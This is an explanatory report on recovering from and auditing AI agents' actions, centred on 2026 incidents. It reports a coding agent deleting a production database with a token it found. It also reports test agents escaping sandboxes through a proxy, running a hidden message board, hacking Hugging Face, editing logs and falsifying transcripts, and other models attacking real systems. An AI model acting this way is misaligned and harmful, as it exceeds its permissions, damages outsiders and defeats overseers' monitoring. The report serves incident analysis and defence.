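All the methods also delivered 500 valid emails, so Atomix didn't succeed simply by blocking everything. But the last row shows how much depends on someone classifying each tool correctly. For ordinary recovery, Atomix had little advantage over checkpoints. In a test with frequent tool failures, it completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for checkpoint replay.

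While Atomix holds an email, the agent receives only a message that the email is queued. That is enough for a confirmation email but not for a payment whose receipt the agent needs for its next step. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both succeed or both fail. If it releases a payment and the email then fails permanently, someone has to deal with a half-finished transaction.

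### Making amends afterwards

A compensating action is meant to make up for an effect that has already happened, for example by refunding a payment, cancelling a reservation or sending a correction. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that manage compensating actions for agents. SagaLLM prepares one for each step in advance and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions, which a separate undo agent works through.

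Compensation can leave some of the harm in place. A hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and a customer whose card was charged twice may miss another payment before the refund arrives. For this reason, Li still counts a duplicate charge as a duplicate after it has been refunded. If a customer list is leaked, a follow-up message can't make the recipient forget it.

The agent may also lack information about whether compensation is possible. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets suppliers mark their tools as read-only or destructive. But as *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes, these labels don't directly specify which action would reverse the effect, who may perform it, what it would cost or how long it remains available. An agent told about a three-day refund limit would have more reason to check the invoice before paying.

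Rollback is rare in research too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It recommends linking each external effect to the information that justified it. If someone later discovers that a supplier's bank details were false, they can then find every payment that relied on those details.

### Remembering what has happened

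A durable effect record is a list of external actions stored outside the recovery boundary, so rollback doesn't erase it. Zheng and colleagues propose software that compares each request from a restored agent with such a list. If the agent requests the same payment again, the software returns the earlier result. If the recipient has changed, it blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task.

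The researchers hadn't built this software when they published the proposal. It would use a language model to decide whether two requests have the same purpose, and the model could make mistakes. The software might also crash after making the payment but before recording it, the same gap that affects checkpoints. To reduce this risk, it can record its intention first and the result afterwards. A crash then leaves an entry for a payment with an unknown result, so someone knows to check with the bank. If the entry includes an idempotency key that the bank accepts, the software can safely send the request again.

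Payments approved by a person still need a record. In the double-payment case, a person had approved the invoice, and rollback made that approval usable again. Zheng and colleagues found that a simulated service accepted a used approval in both attempts when it checked only that the approval was genuine, but rejected used approvals when it kept its own list of them. Each approval should therefore specify one payment, and the payment service should record when that approval has been used.

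Asking a person can still prevent mistakes. Li found that actions the agents couldn't check led to duplicates less often (13 per cent) than ordinary actions they could check (28 to 31 per cent). The strongest models asked a human operator in 87 per cent of the runs where they had no way to check. But Li's simulated operator knew exactly what had happened and answered within 15 minutes. A real operator may have to search several systems, or may approve the request because it looks routine.

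### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system, when it hit a credential mismatch. While looking for a workaround, it found an access token in an unrelated file.

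The agent used the token to send one deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked to.

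Several controls failed. The written instruction didn't stop the agent, and the token gave it access to the whole Railway account. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its programming interface carried them out immediately. Abdelwahab, who writes for Railway, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the interface treated the request like any other with a valid token. The request showed what the agent had deleted, but nothing in it indicated that the owner didn't want it deleted.

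Restoring the agent's conversation or project files would not have brought the database back. The deletion also hid the ordinary backups, and PocketOS restarted from a three-month-old copy. Techlomedia (2026) reports that the company began rebuilding the missing data from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that disrupted the company's customers.

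On 27 April the founder announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete, so early reports of permanent loss were wrong. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, but doesn't say whether the recovered data came from them. Either way, PocketOS depended on its supplier having a copy that the agent's request hadn't destroyed.

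Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API and also delays deleting backups. A customer can reverse a similar mistake if someone notices it within two days.

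## What must an audit log record, and when can it be trusted?

Railway couldn't tell from the request that deleted PocketOS's database where the agent had found its access token or what task it was working on. Only a record from the agent's side could show that, and only if someone had set it up beforehand to capture enough detail.

### What an entry has to contain

An investigator should be able to reconstruct a run from its log without asking the agent what happened. The table lists the fields this requires, with the invoice agent's edit to the rounding code as an example.

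| Field | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Which agent acted, and which model chose the action? | Invoice agent 3.2, with the exact model version |
| Authority | Whose permission did it use, and what did that cover? | Developer's login, project folder only |
| Input | What had the model read before it acted? | Bug report 212 and the latest test output |
| Tool call and arguments | What exactly did it request? | Replace line 40 of the rounding file |
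| Result | What did the tool report? | "File saved" |
| State change | What is different now? | The file's fingerprint before and after the edit |
| Checkpoint identifier | Which saved state did this attempt start from? | Checkpoint 44, second attempt |
| Time | When did the action start and finish? | 14:02:07 to 14:02:08 |
| Links to other agents | Who assigned the work, and who received the outcome? | Task 17 from the planning agent |

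The result is only what the tool reported, so the log needs a separate field for what actually changed. The log must also record the agent's permissions at the time of the action, because an administrator may change them before anyone investigates.

The checkpoint identifier distinguishes steps that are repeated after a rollback. If the tester restores step 44 and continues, the run has two versions of step 45, and an investigator may need to know which one sent an email. The log itself, like a durable effect record, must be stored outside the recovery boundary.

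An investigator may blame the wrong agent if the log doesn't link the agents' entries. For example, if a planning agent passes on a false total, every entry for the invoice agent can look correct. Timestamps help connect the entries, but the clocks on two machines may differ by a few seconds, so it's useful to number the messages as well.

### Transcripts, system logs and network logs

No single record contains all these fields, because each piece of software sees only part of the run.

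| Record | What produces it | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The harness | What the model read, requested and received | What a program did after the harness started it |
| System log | The operating system | Programs started, files opened, logins | Why it happened, and which agent was responsible if several share a login |
| Network log | A proxy or firewall | Destinations, times and amounts of data | The contents of encrypted traffic, and traffic that takes another route |

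Suppose the invoice agent runs a script from the project folder. The transcript records the command and the reply "Done". The system log shows that the script opened the customer list, and the network log shows that it sent four megabytes to an unfamiliar address. An investigator with only the transcript would see nothing unusual, while one with only the other two logs would see the leak but not the bug report containing the instruction to run the script. One product that the IBM team tested relied on its cloud infrastructure's ordinary logs, so an investigator would be missing much the same information about what prompted the agent to act.

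### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records software produces about its own operation. It describes each operation as a span, which has a start and end time and can point to the span that caused it. A developer can therefore follow a request from an agent to a model, then to a tool, then to another agent, if all of them produce spans.

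OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, and for the conversation it is working in. Separate fields record the model that the developer requested and the model that responded, because a general name such as "gpt-4" can refer to several versions. For tool calls, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds fields for the tool's name, an identifier for the call and the type of any error. In the versions from April 2026, neither document has a field for the agent's authority, a checkpoint or a state change. Developers can add their own fields, but other companies' software won't be able to interpret them.

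By default, the conventions also leave out the model's instructions, inputs and outputs, and a developer has to opt in to record a tool call's arguments and result. The invoice agent's span would show a call to an email tool at 14:02 without an error, but not the email's recipient or contents.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in each of five successive releases, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's supplier. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository and stopped maintaining the old page, *Generative AI semantic conventions*. Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that on 21 August the new repository still had no official release and carried the status "Development". OpenTelemetry tells existing tools not to switch versions by default,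 so two programs on the same system may use different names for the same thing. An investigator who searches for only one name will miss the entries that use the other.

A shared format also doesn't create any records. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway between agents and models that can log every request passing through it, but Wang acknowledges that it can't record tools that run locally or calls that take another route. The harness has to record those.

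### A chain of three entries

A complete log is of little use if somebody can change it afterwards undetected. A hash chain reveals such changes by using digests, short strings that a program calculates from text. The same text always gives the same digest, and with a good digest function nobody can feasibly find a different text that gives the same one.

Each entry in the chain stores the digest of the entry before it. If e(n) is the content of entry n and H is the digest function, the digest of that entry is:

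d(n) = H(e(n), d(n − 1))

Here is a chain of three entries, with invented digests much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Content | Stored digest of the previous entry | Digest of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, agent opened invoice 1042 | None | a41 |
| 2 | 14:03, agent paid the supplier £1,999 | a41 | 7c9 |
| 3 | 14:05, agent closed the invoice | 7c9 | e20 |

Suppose somebody later changes the payment in entry 2 to £199. An auditor recalculates the digest of entry 2 and gets 15d. Entry 3 still contains 7c9, so the auditor knows that the log has changed.

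A person with full control of the log could also recalculate the later digests to make the chain consistent again. But the last digest would no longer be e20, so an auditor who had kept a copy of e20 elsewhere would notice. The chain therefore protects the log only up to the last digest that somebody has copied to a system the person can't change. A company that copies the digest once a day could lose a day of reliable records.

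The chain can't reveal an event that was never logged. If the agent emailed the customer list to a stranger at 14:04 and nobody had set up logging for emails, the three entries would still fit together. The chain also can't correct an entry that was false from the start. If the payment tool reported £199 when the bank had transferred £1,999, the chain would preserve the wrong figure. To find either problem, the auditor has to check a separate source, such as the mail server's records or a bank statement.

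### Records the agent can't reach

An agent with access to its own log can damage it by mistake, for example by deleting the wrong folder, or change it on purpose. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some agents in the attack on Hugging Face could edit or delete log files inside their own containers. OpenAI also had transcripts outside those containers, and the investigators used these.

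The harness or the host machine should therefore write the log and send each entry directly to a separate system. That system should accept new entries but refuse changes to old ones, and the agent should have no credentials for it. The developer also has to decide what happens if the logging system fails. In a stress test, it makes sense to stop the run, since an unrecorded run is of little use. A company whose agents answer customers may prefer to continue and accept a gap in the log.

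Moving the log outside the sandbox protects entries after the harness has written them. But the harness can record only the result that the sandbox returns for a command, so a false result can still enter the log. The tester needs a second record that doesn't depend on the first, such as a proxy's log or a bank's list of payments, which could expose the error. A dashboard built from the original log would repeat it.

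The comparison has to run in both directions. A payment that appears in the agent's log but not at the bank may have failed without the agent detecting it. A payment that appears only at the bank may be one the agent made but no longer has in its memory, like the first of the two payments in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt the attack

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had to reconstruct the July attack without access to OpenAI's transcripts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used language-model agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents produced a timeline, identified the credentials that the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The work took hours, and the company estimates that it would usually take days. At ten seconds per event, a person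 would need about 47 hours to read the log once.

The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. Running the model there also kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials inside the company.

Hugging Face needed more than its own logs for this reconstruction. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. The attackers had used a hijacked sandbox at another company as their base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion. It then matched those logs with records from its own platform. An action that appears in both is stronger evidence than one that appears in only one, because the two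 systems have different owners.

The total includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the real number may be higher. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them, or 44 per cent, took place on 11 July. The company deciphered most but not all of the commands that the attackers had encrypted. It also found no bulk copying of databases from the machines it examined. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that this doesn't prove that no data left the machines.

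The records also contained little evidence of who was acting and why. On 16 July, Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack. In its later timeline, it referred to "the agent" and inferred that the agent was trying to steal the solutions to a test. Investigators with access to the transcripts reached different conclusions on both points.

### Over a thousand transcripts and 70,000 messages

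Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, most very long and many with millions of tokens. They also had a copy of the more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that the agents had set up without permission.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. The messages also revealed links that Hugging Face couldn't have seen. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received work from a single coordinating agent, either directly or through others.

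Three people couldn't read all this material in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The work used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went on analysing the messages.

The investigators call these AI agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent gave a harmful code change an innocent-sounding description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. Git stores the history of code as a hash chain, but it would have preserved the false description unchanged. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol. The investigators saw no sign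 that Sol was lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

To check whether the transcripts were complete, the researchers took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimate that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Even if they had found all 100, about 3 per cent of the messages could still have come from actions missing from the transcripts, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The check also can't detect a missing transcript if the agent never wrote on the board.

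The records had other weaknesses:

- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, so the investigators think they had a bit over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the board.
- The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by the day before, agents had gained administrator permissions on the machines that ran it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but they can't rule it out.
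- Agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, in what appeared to be small tests, though the investigators can't exclude subtler cases.

OpenAI also controlled the evidence. It chose the dates the investigation covered, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. It first provided only about 285 transcripts, then a much larger set after the investigators described the limits of the first, and they revised their report significantly. The main findings about numbers and coordination are well supported, because the messages and transcripts confirm one another. The accounts of individual agents are weaker, since they often rely on a summary by Sol that nobody could fully check.

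### What written reasoning can prove

The transcripts included what the agents wrote while deciding what to do. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, then joined in to help the other agents. This is good evidence that they were aware of the restriction when they acted. With only a list of commands, a reader couldn't tell them from agents that had never seen the restriction.

An audit log is weaker evidence of why agents acted than of what they did, because a stated reason may not have caused the action, as with the errors GPT-6 Astra invented in AISI's simulation. The lack of any mention of cheating proves even less, because a model can cheat without saying so.

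An investigator can test a stated reason by rerunning the agent from a checkpoint. Suppose the invoice agent wrote that it changed the software test because the bug report told it to. If it changes the test just as often without that instruction, the instruction wasn't the main cause.

Written reasoning may also become less useful to investigators as models learn that people read it, because they might start to disguise it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents made little effort to do this, even when they aimed to hide their actions from the scoring program.

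Outsiders may not see the text at all. OpenAI let the investigators quote only 30 passages, so they had to paraphrase others. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry's agent spans don't expose a model's private reasoning either.

### The cost of recording everything

A log that stores the model's whole input at every step grows quickly, because each input repeats the earlier conversation. Suppose each step of a run adds 1,000 tokens and the harness never shortens the prompt. After 300 steps the conversation contains 300,000 tokens, but the log contains about 45 million. Storing each new piece once and referring back to it avoids this. If the harness shortens the prompt, the log also has to keep the shortened version, since that is what the model received next.

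Too much detail can also make a log hard to use. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry stopped recording each message as a separate event because long conversations produced so many events that developers struggled to search them.

Privacy is a harder problem than storage. The invoice agent's transcript could contain customers' names, their debts and any password the agent read, so the log might be worth more to a thief than the accounts program. OpenTelemetry suggests recording full content inside the spans mainly where the volume is manageable and privacy law doesn't apply or allows it, such as in tests before release. For live systems, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only a reference in the span.

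That arrangement also works well with a hash chain. If the chain contains only a digest of each message, the company can delete a customer's message on request without breaking the chain. It should add random data to each message before calculating its digest, because otherwise somebody could guess a short message, such as a phone number, and check the guess against the digest. The company loses the deleted text as evidence, so it has to decide how long an investigation might need it.

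### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used to select job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or operate critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would usually be covered, but one that repairs invoice software probably would not.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly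 on data protection, requires otherwise.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the three above. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

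A company could meet Article 12 with a much thinner log than an investigator would want. The article specifies a short list of fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. It doesn't require a hash chain, storage outside the sandbox or a comparison with independent records. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system's release, except for tests in real-world conditions. Most stress tests take place at that stage, so testers will usually have to decide for themselves what to record.

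## How did test sandboxes fail in 2026, and who noticed?

A record of what an agent did helps only if someone responds to it. Around 26 May 2026, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff saw agents using the internet without permission. They saw further signs in June and early July, but each time the tests continued or soon restarted. Anthropic's transcripts contained evidence of similar breaches for months before the company looked for it.

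### The warnings before the attack

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, each run of its agents had its own container without direct internet access. The agents fetched software libraries through Artifactory, a package proxy made by JFrog, and many of them shared a single login for it.

The first known trouble arose during ordinary training tasks, not tests of hacking skill. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to break through the proxy to the internet and failed, but left a file behind. On 12 May another agent left a note on the proxy asking for a missing file. Others found such notes the next day and began writing their own, which turned the proxy into a message board. This was a failure of access control, because the shared login already let the agents write to the proxy without exploiting a flaw.

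By 26 May the egress controls had also failed, because agents, partly with help from the message board, had found a flaw in the proxy that gave them internet access. Around then, an internal team noticed the messages and the disallowed internet use. But in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board.

On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the proxy. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The next day OpenAI's security monitoring flagged a scan of the internal network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the proxy as a message board and a route to other systems. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

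Detection worked that day, and the responders understood much of what was happening, but they made the wrong decision. The alert may have seemed less serious than it was because a hacking test is meant to produce activity that looks like hacking.

The agents kept their access for another week. On 4 July their traffic overloaded the proxy and it stopped working. On 5 July, responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised account, along with added software that could run commands. They took the proxy offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

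### Back online within a day

OpenAI spent two days on repairs. It removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, and limited the requests they could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. An agent reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

The repairs had closed the known routes, but agents were still connected to the same kind of proxy and soon found other flaws in it. On 8 July they set up a new message board. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Its training had overlapped with the first message board, so it may have learned to look for one.

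On 9 July two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's outer network controls stopped the second agent when it tried to reach the internet. The agent then got around those controls through the proxy. The controls had worked as designed, but they depended on a service that the agents could exploit.

Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face, using login details that its users had exposed online and flaws in the company's own systems. At this stage Hugging Face's defences failed, in addition to OpenAI's. The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one container to controlling machines across several clusters. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face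 found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently linked to the tests.

### Who noticed first?

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Booth reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. It announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe.

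OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July in response to a separate attack, in which agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents broke out of a container onto the machine that ran it and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had detected them.

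On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation and had also found the address of OpenAI's proxy. The companies could now connect the two investigations.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its report, however, OpenAI attributes the discovery to its own alert. California also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs, and the dates in OpenAI's report give that allegation considerable support. No court has yet tested the allegations.

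### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

OpenAI first blocked outgoing traffic from the research sandboxes, required every run to use a microVM, and removed the package proxy. In the longer term, it plans to bar high-risk runs from any direct or indirect route to the internet. Separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster are meant to enforce this, so that no single flaw lets a run reach the internet.

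This hardening was incomplete. On 20 September a model in training reached the internet through a mistake in configuring DNS, the system that looks up website addresses. OpenAI had also kept some connections for measurements, logging and authentication. OpenAI then told other agents to attack its defences, and they found flaws in almost every one of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Sending logs out of a sandbox protects them from the agent but also creates a connection that the agent might exploit.

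Engadget reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the attacking agents escaped from the virtual machines and found a way to communicate through the processor they shared. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and added checks for covert collaboration. These tests are good evidence that agents can find flaws before an attacker does, but they don't show how many remain.

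OpenAI made larger changes to its monitoring. In July it focused on agents its own staff used for coding, and less on research runs. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its most advanced models, as well as their evaluations. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool calls, and investigating agents can examine the full transcript before deciding whether to involve a person.

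When OpenAI replayed the July records through this system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI seems to be counting from the escape on the night of 9 July. Agents had first reached the internet about 76 hours before they extracted anything from Hugging Face's machines, so a monitor that detected that first contact would have given much more warning. The replay was also a favourable test, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

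The September breach is better evidence because nobody had planned it. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The corresponding delay in July was 11 days.

OpenAI's response may have been the weak point in September. Under its August plan, staff are expected to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that the September run continued for two hours after detection before reviewers intervened. OpenAI's figures describe when the review began, so they don't conflict with California's allegation. If both are right, OpenAI noticed the breach quickly but either missed its own deadline or hadn't yet put the rule into practice. It was also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert.

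The rest of the incident-response plan deals with the failures of May and June. It sets severity levels, lists the teams that must be told about each kind of misbehaviour, and specifies who can stop a run. Under these rules, a team that notices an unauthorised message board should no longer be the only one that knows about it.

The evidence is thinnest for the changes to training. OpenAI plans to penalise unsafe methods more consistently, add more examples of harm to outsiders, and set thresholds for interrupting a training run. In preliminary experiments, ExploitGym agents attacked infrastructure outside their task less than a hundredth as often when they had the instructions and harness that OpenAI gives its customers' agents. That reduction comes from the instructions and harness, so it doesn't show that new training has changed the model.

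OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, partly because of the model's unauthorised behaviour, according to *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026). The new methods had evidently not solved the problem by then, although OpenAI may have done much of the model's training before introducing them.

OpenAI reported nearly all these results itself. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

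### An open connection at a shared supplier

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for unplanned internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. The agents could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

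Meta and Google later disclosed breaches in tests that Irregular had also run:

| Company | What its agents reached | How the breach came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Systems of three organisations | A search of old transcripts | About three months for the earliest, from April to 24 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Another outside system | A check of transcripts that the first search had missed | At least seven months, from January |
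| Meta | One company's systems | Meta disclosed it on 5 August | The Associated Press gives no date for the breach |
| Google | Systems of three companies | Google confirmed it after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal* | About four months from the breach in May to disclosure |

The Associated Press reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration, which Irregular said was the same issue Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Google's model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Because the companies shared a supplier, one bad connection could expose several companies' agents to the internet, so these incidents are weak evidence of whose models are safest.

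Anthropic's three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, it had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real one, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

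Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. The agent had earlier reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

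An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It ended the attack after it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging because the model was the newest of the three, but rightly adds that the incidents weren't a controlled comparison. The scenarios differed, and even the newest model stopped only after the break-in.

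Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted its hacking tests that day, found the three incidents on 24 July and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the time of its announcement hadn't noticed anything. The registry's security system removed the harmful package, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular was watching the test closely enough to stop the upload. Both could have found out earlier, because the transcripts and network logs already existed.

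In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that the first search had missed. The set included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

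Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence that the search works. A search with a 50 per cent chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. The actual search would also miss any breach that left none of the signs the first stage looked for.

### More breaches from before the fixes

In the autumn, OpenAI's review uncovered further incidents. On 24 September Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a public website for health statistics on 18 June, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. The next day OpenAI said its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no evidence of a compromise. Transluce, a research laboratory, reported a failed attack on a US Education Department site by agents that appeared to come from OpenAI. It also found failed attempts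 on a Canadian government site on 28 May and 9 June, but couldn't confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

The Australian incident and the Canadian attempts took place before the July attack, so they show how incomplete OpenAI's knowledge was in July, not that its later fixes failed. The breach of 20 September is a clearer failure of the new controls.

OpenAI also disclosed that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz report in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026) that the company wouldn't say when the agents had posted them or whether they showed real people. In August OpenAI had said the July incident had no effect on customer data. Without a date for the leak, outsiders can't tell whether that statement needs correcting.

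By early October OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations and was reviewing roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that the company had made 27 such incidents public by then, and notes that the larger number doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks.

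On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a different type of incident, in which nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to the Associated Press, the agent was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It needed only an ordinary web form to reach a real website outside the test. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the police.

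### Was the sandbox, the internet or the model to blame?

Some critics blame the companies' security. California calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Anthropic similarly considers its own incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment.

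This explanation fits the Irregular cases well, since a simple check for internet access before each test would have exposed the open connection. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because the agents used previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI could hardly have patched in advance. But by 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents could take over the proxy, so it could have foreseen another escape through the same service when it put another proxy within their reach two days later.

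OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may have been unusual, but OpenAI's own report shows that it could have known about each part before July. It had trained the main model to be persistent, its staff had seen the message board in May and June, and the agent that attacked the proxy on 8 May had done so because its task was impossible.

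Another response is to disconnect dangerous tests from the internet completely. OpenAI adopted this policy for frontier training in October and said that most evaluations don't need the live internet either. Its agents now practise on stored copies of web pages. If the July tests had been truly disconnected, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face.

However, Anthropic believed its tests were already disconnected, as did OpenAI before the breach of 20 September. The policy protects outsiders only if somebody checks from inside the sandbox that no route out remains, and it doesn't protect the company's own network. On 19 July agents took over much of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and they could have done similar damage without accessing Hugging Face.

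Disconnecting an agent from the internet can also make it behave worse if its task still depends on access. The spreadsheet agent started probing the proxy because it couldn't open the files it needed. OpenAI's stored web pages should reduce this risk, but they can't include every file a task might need.

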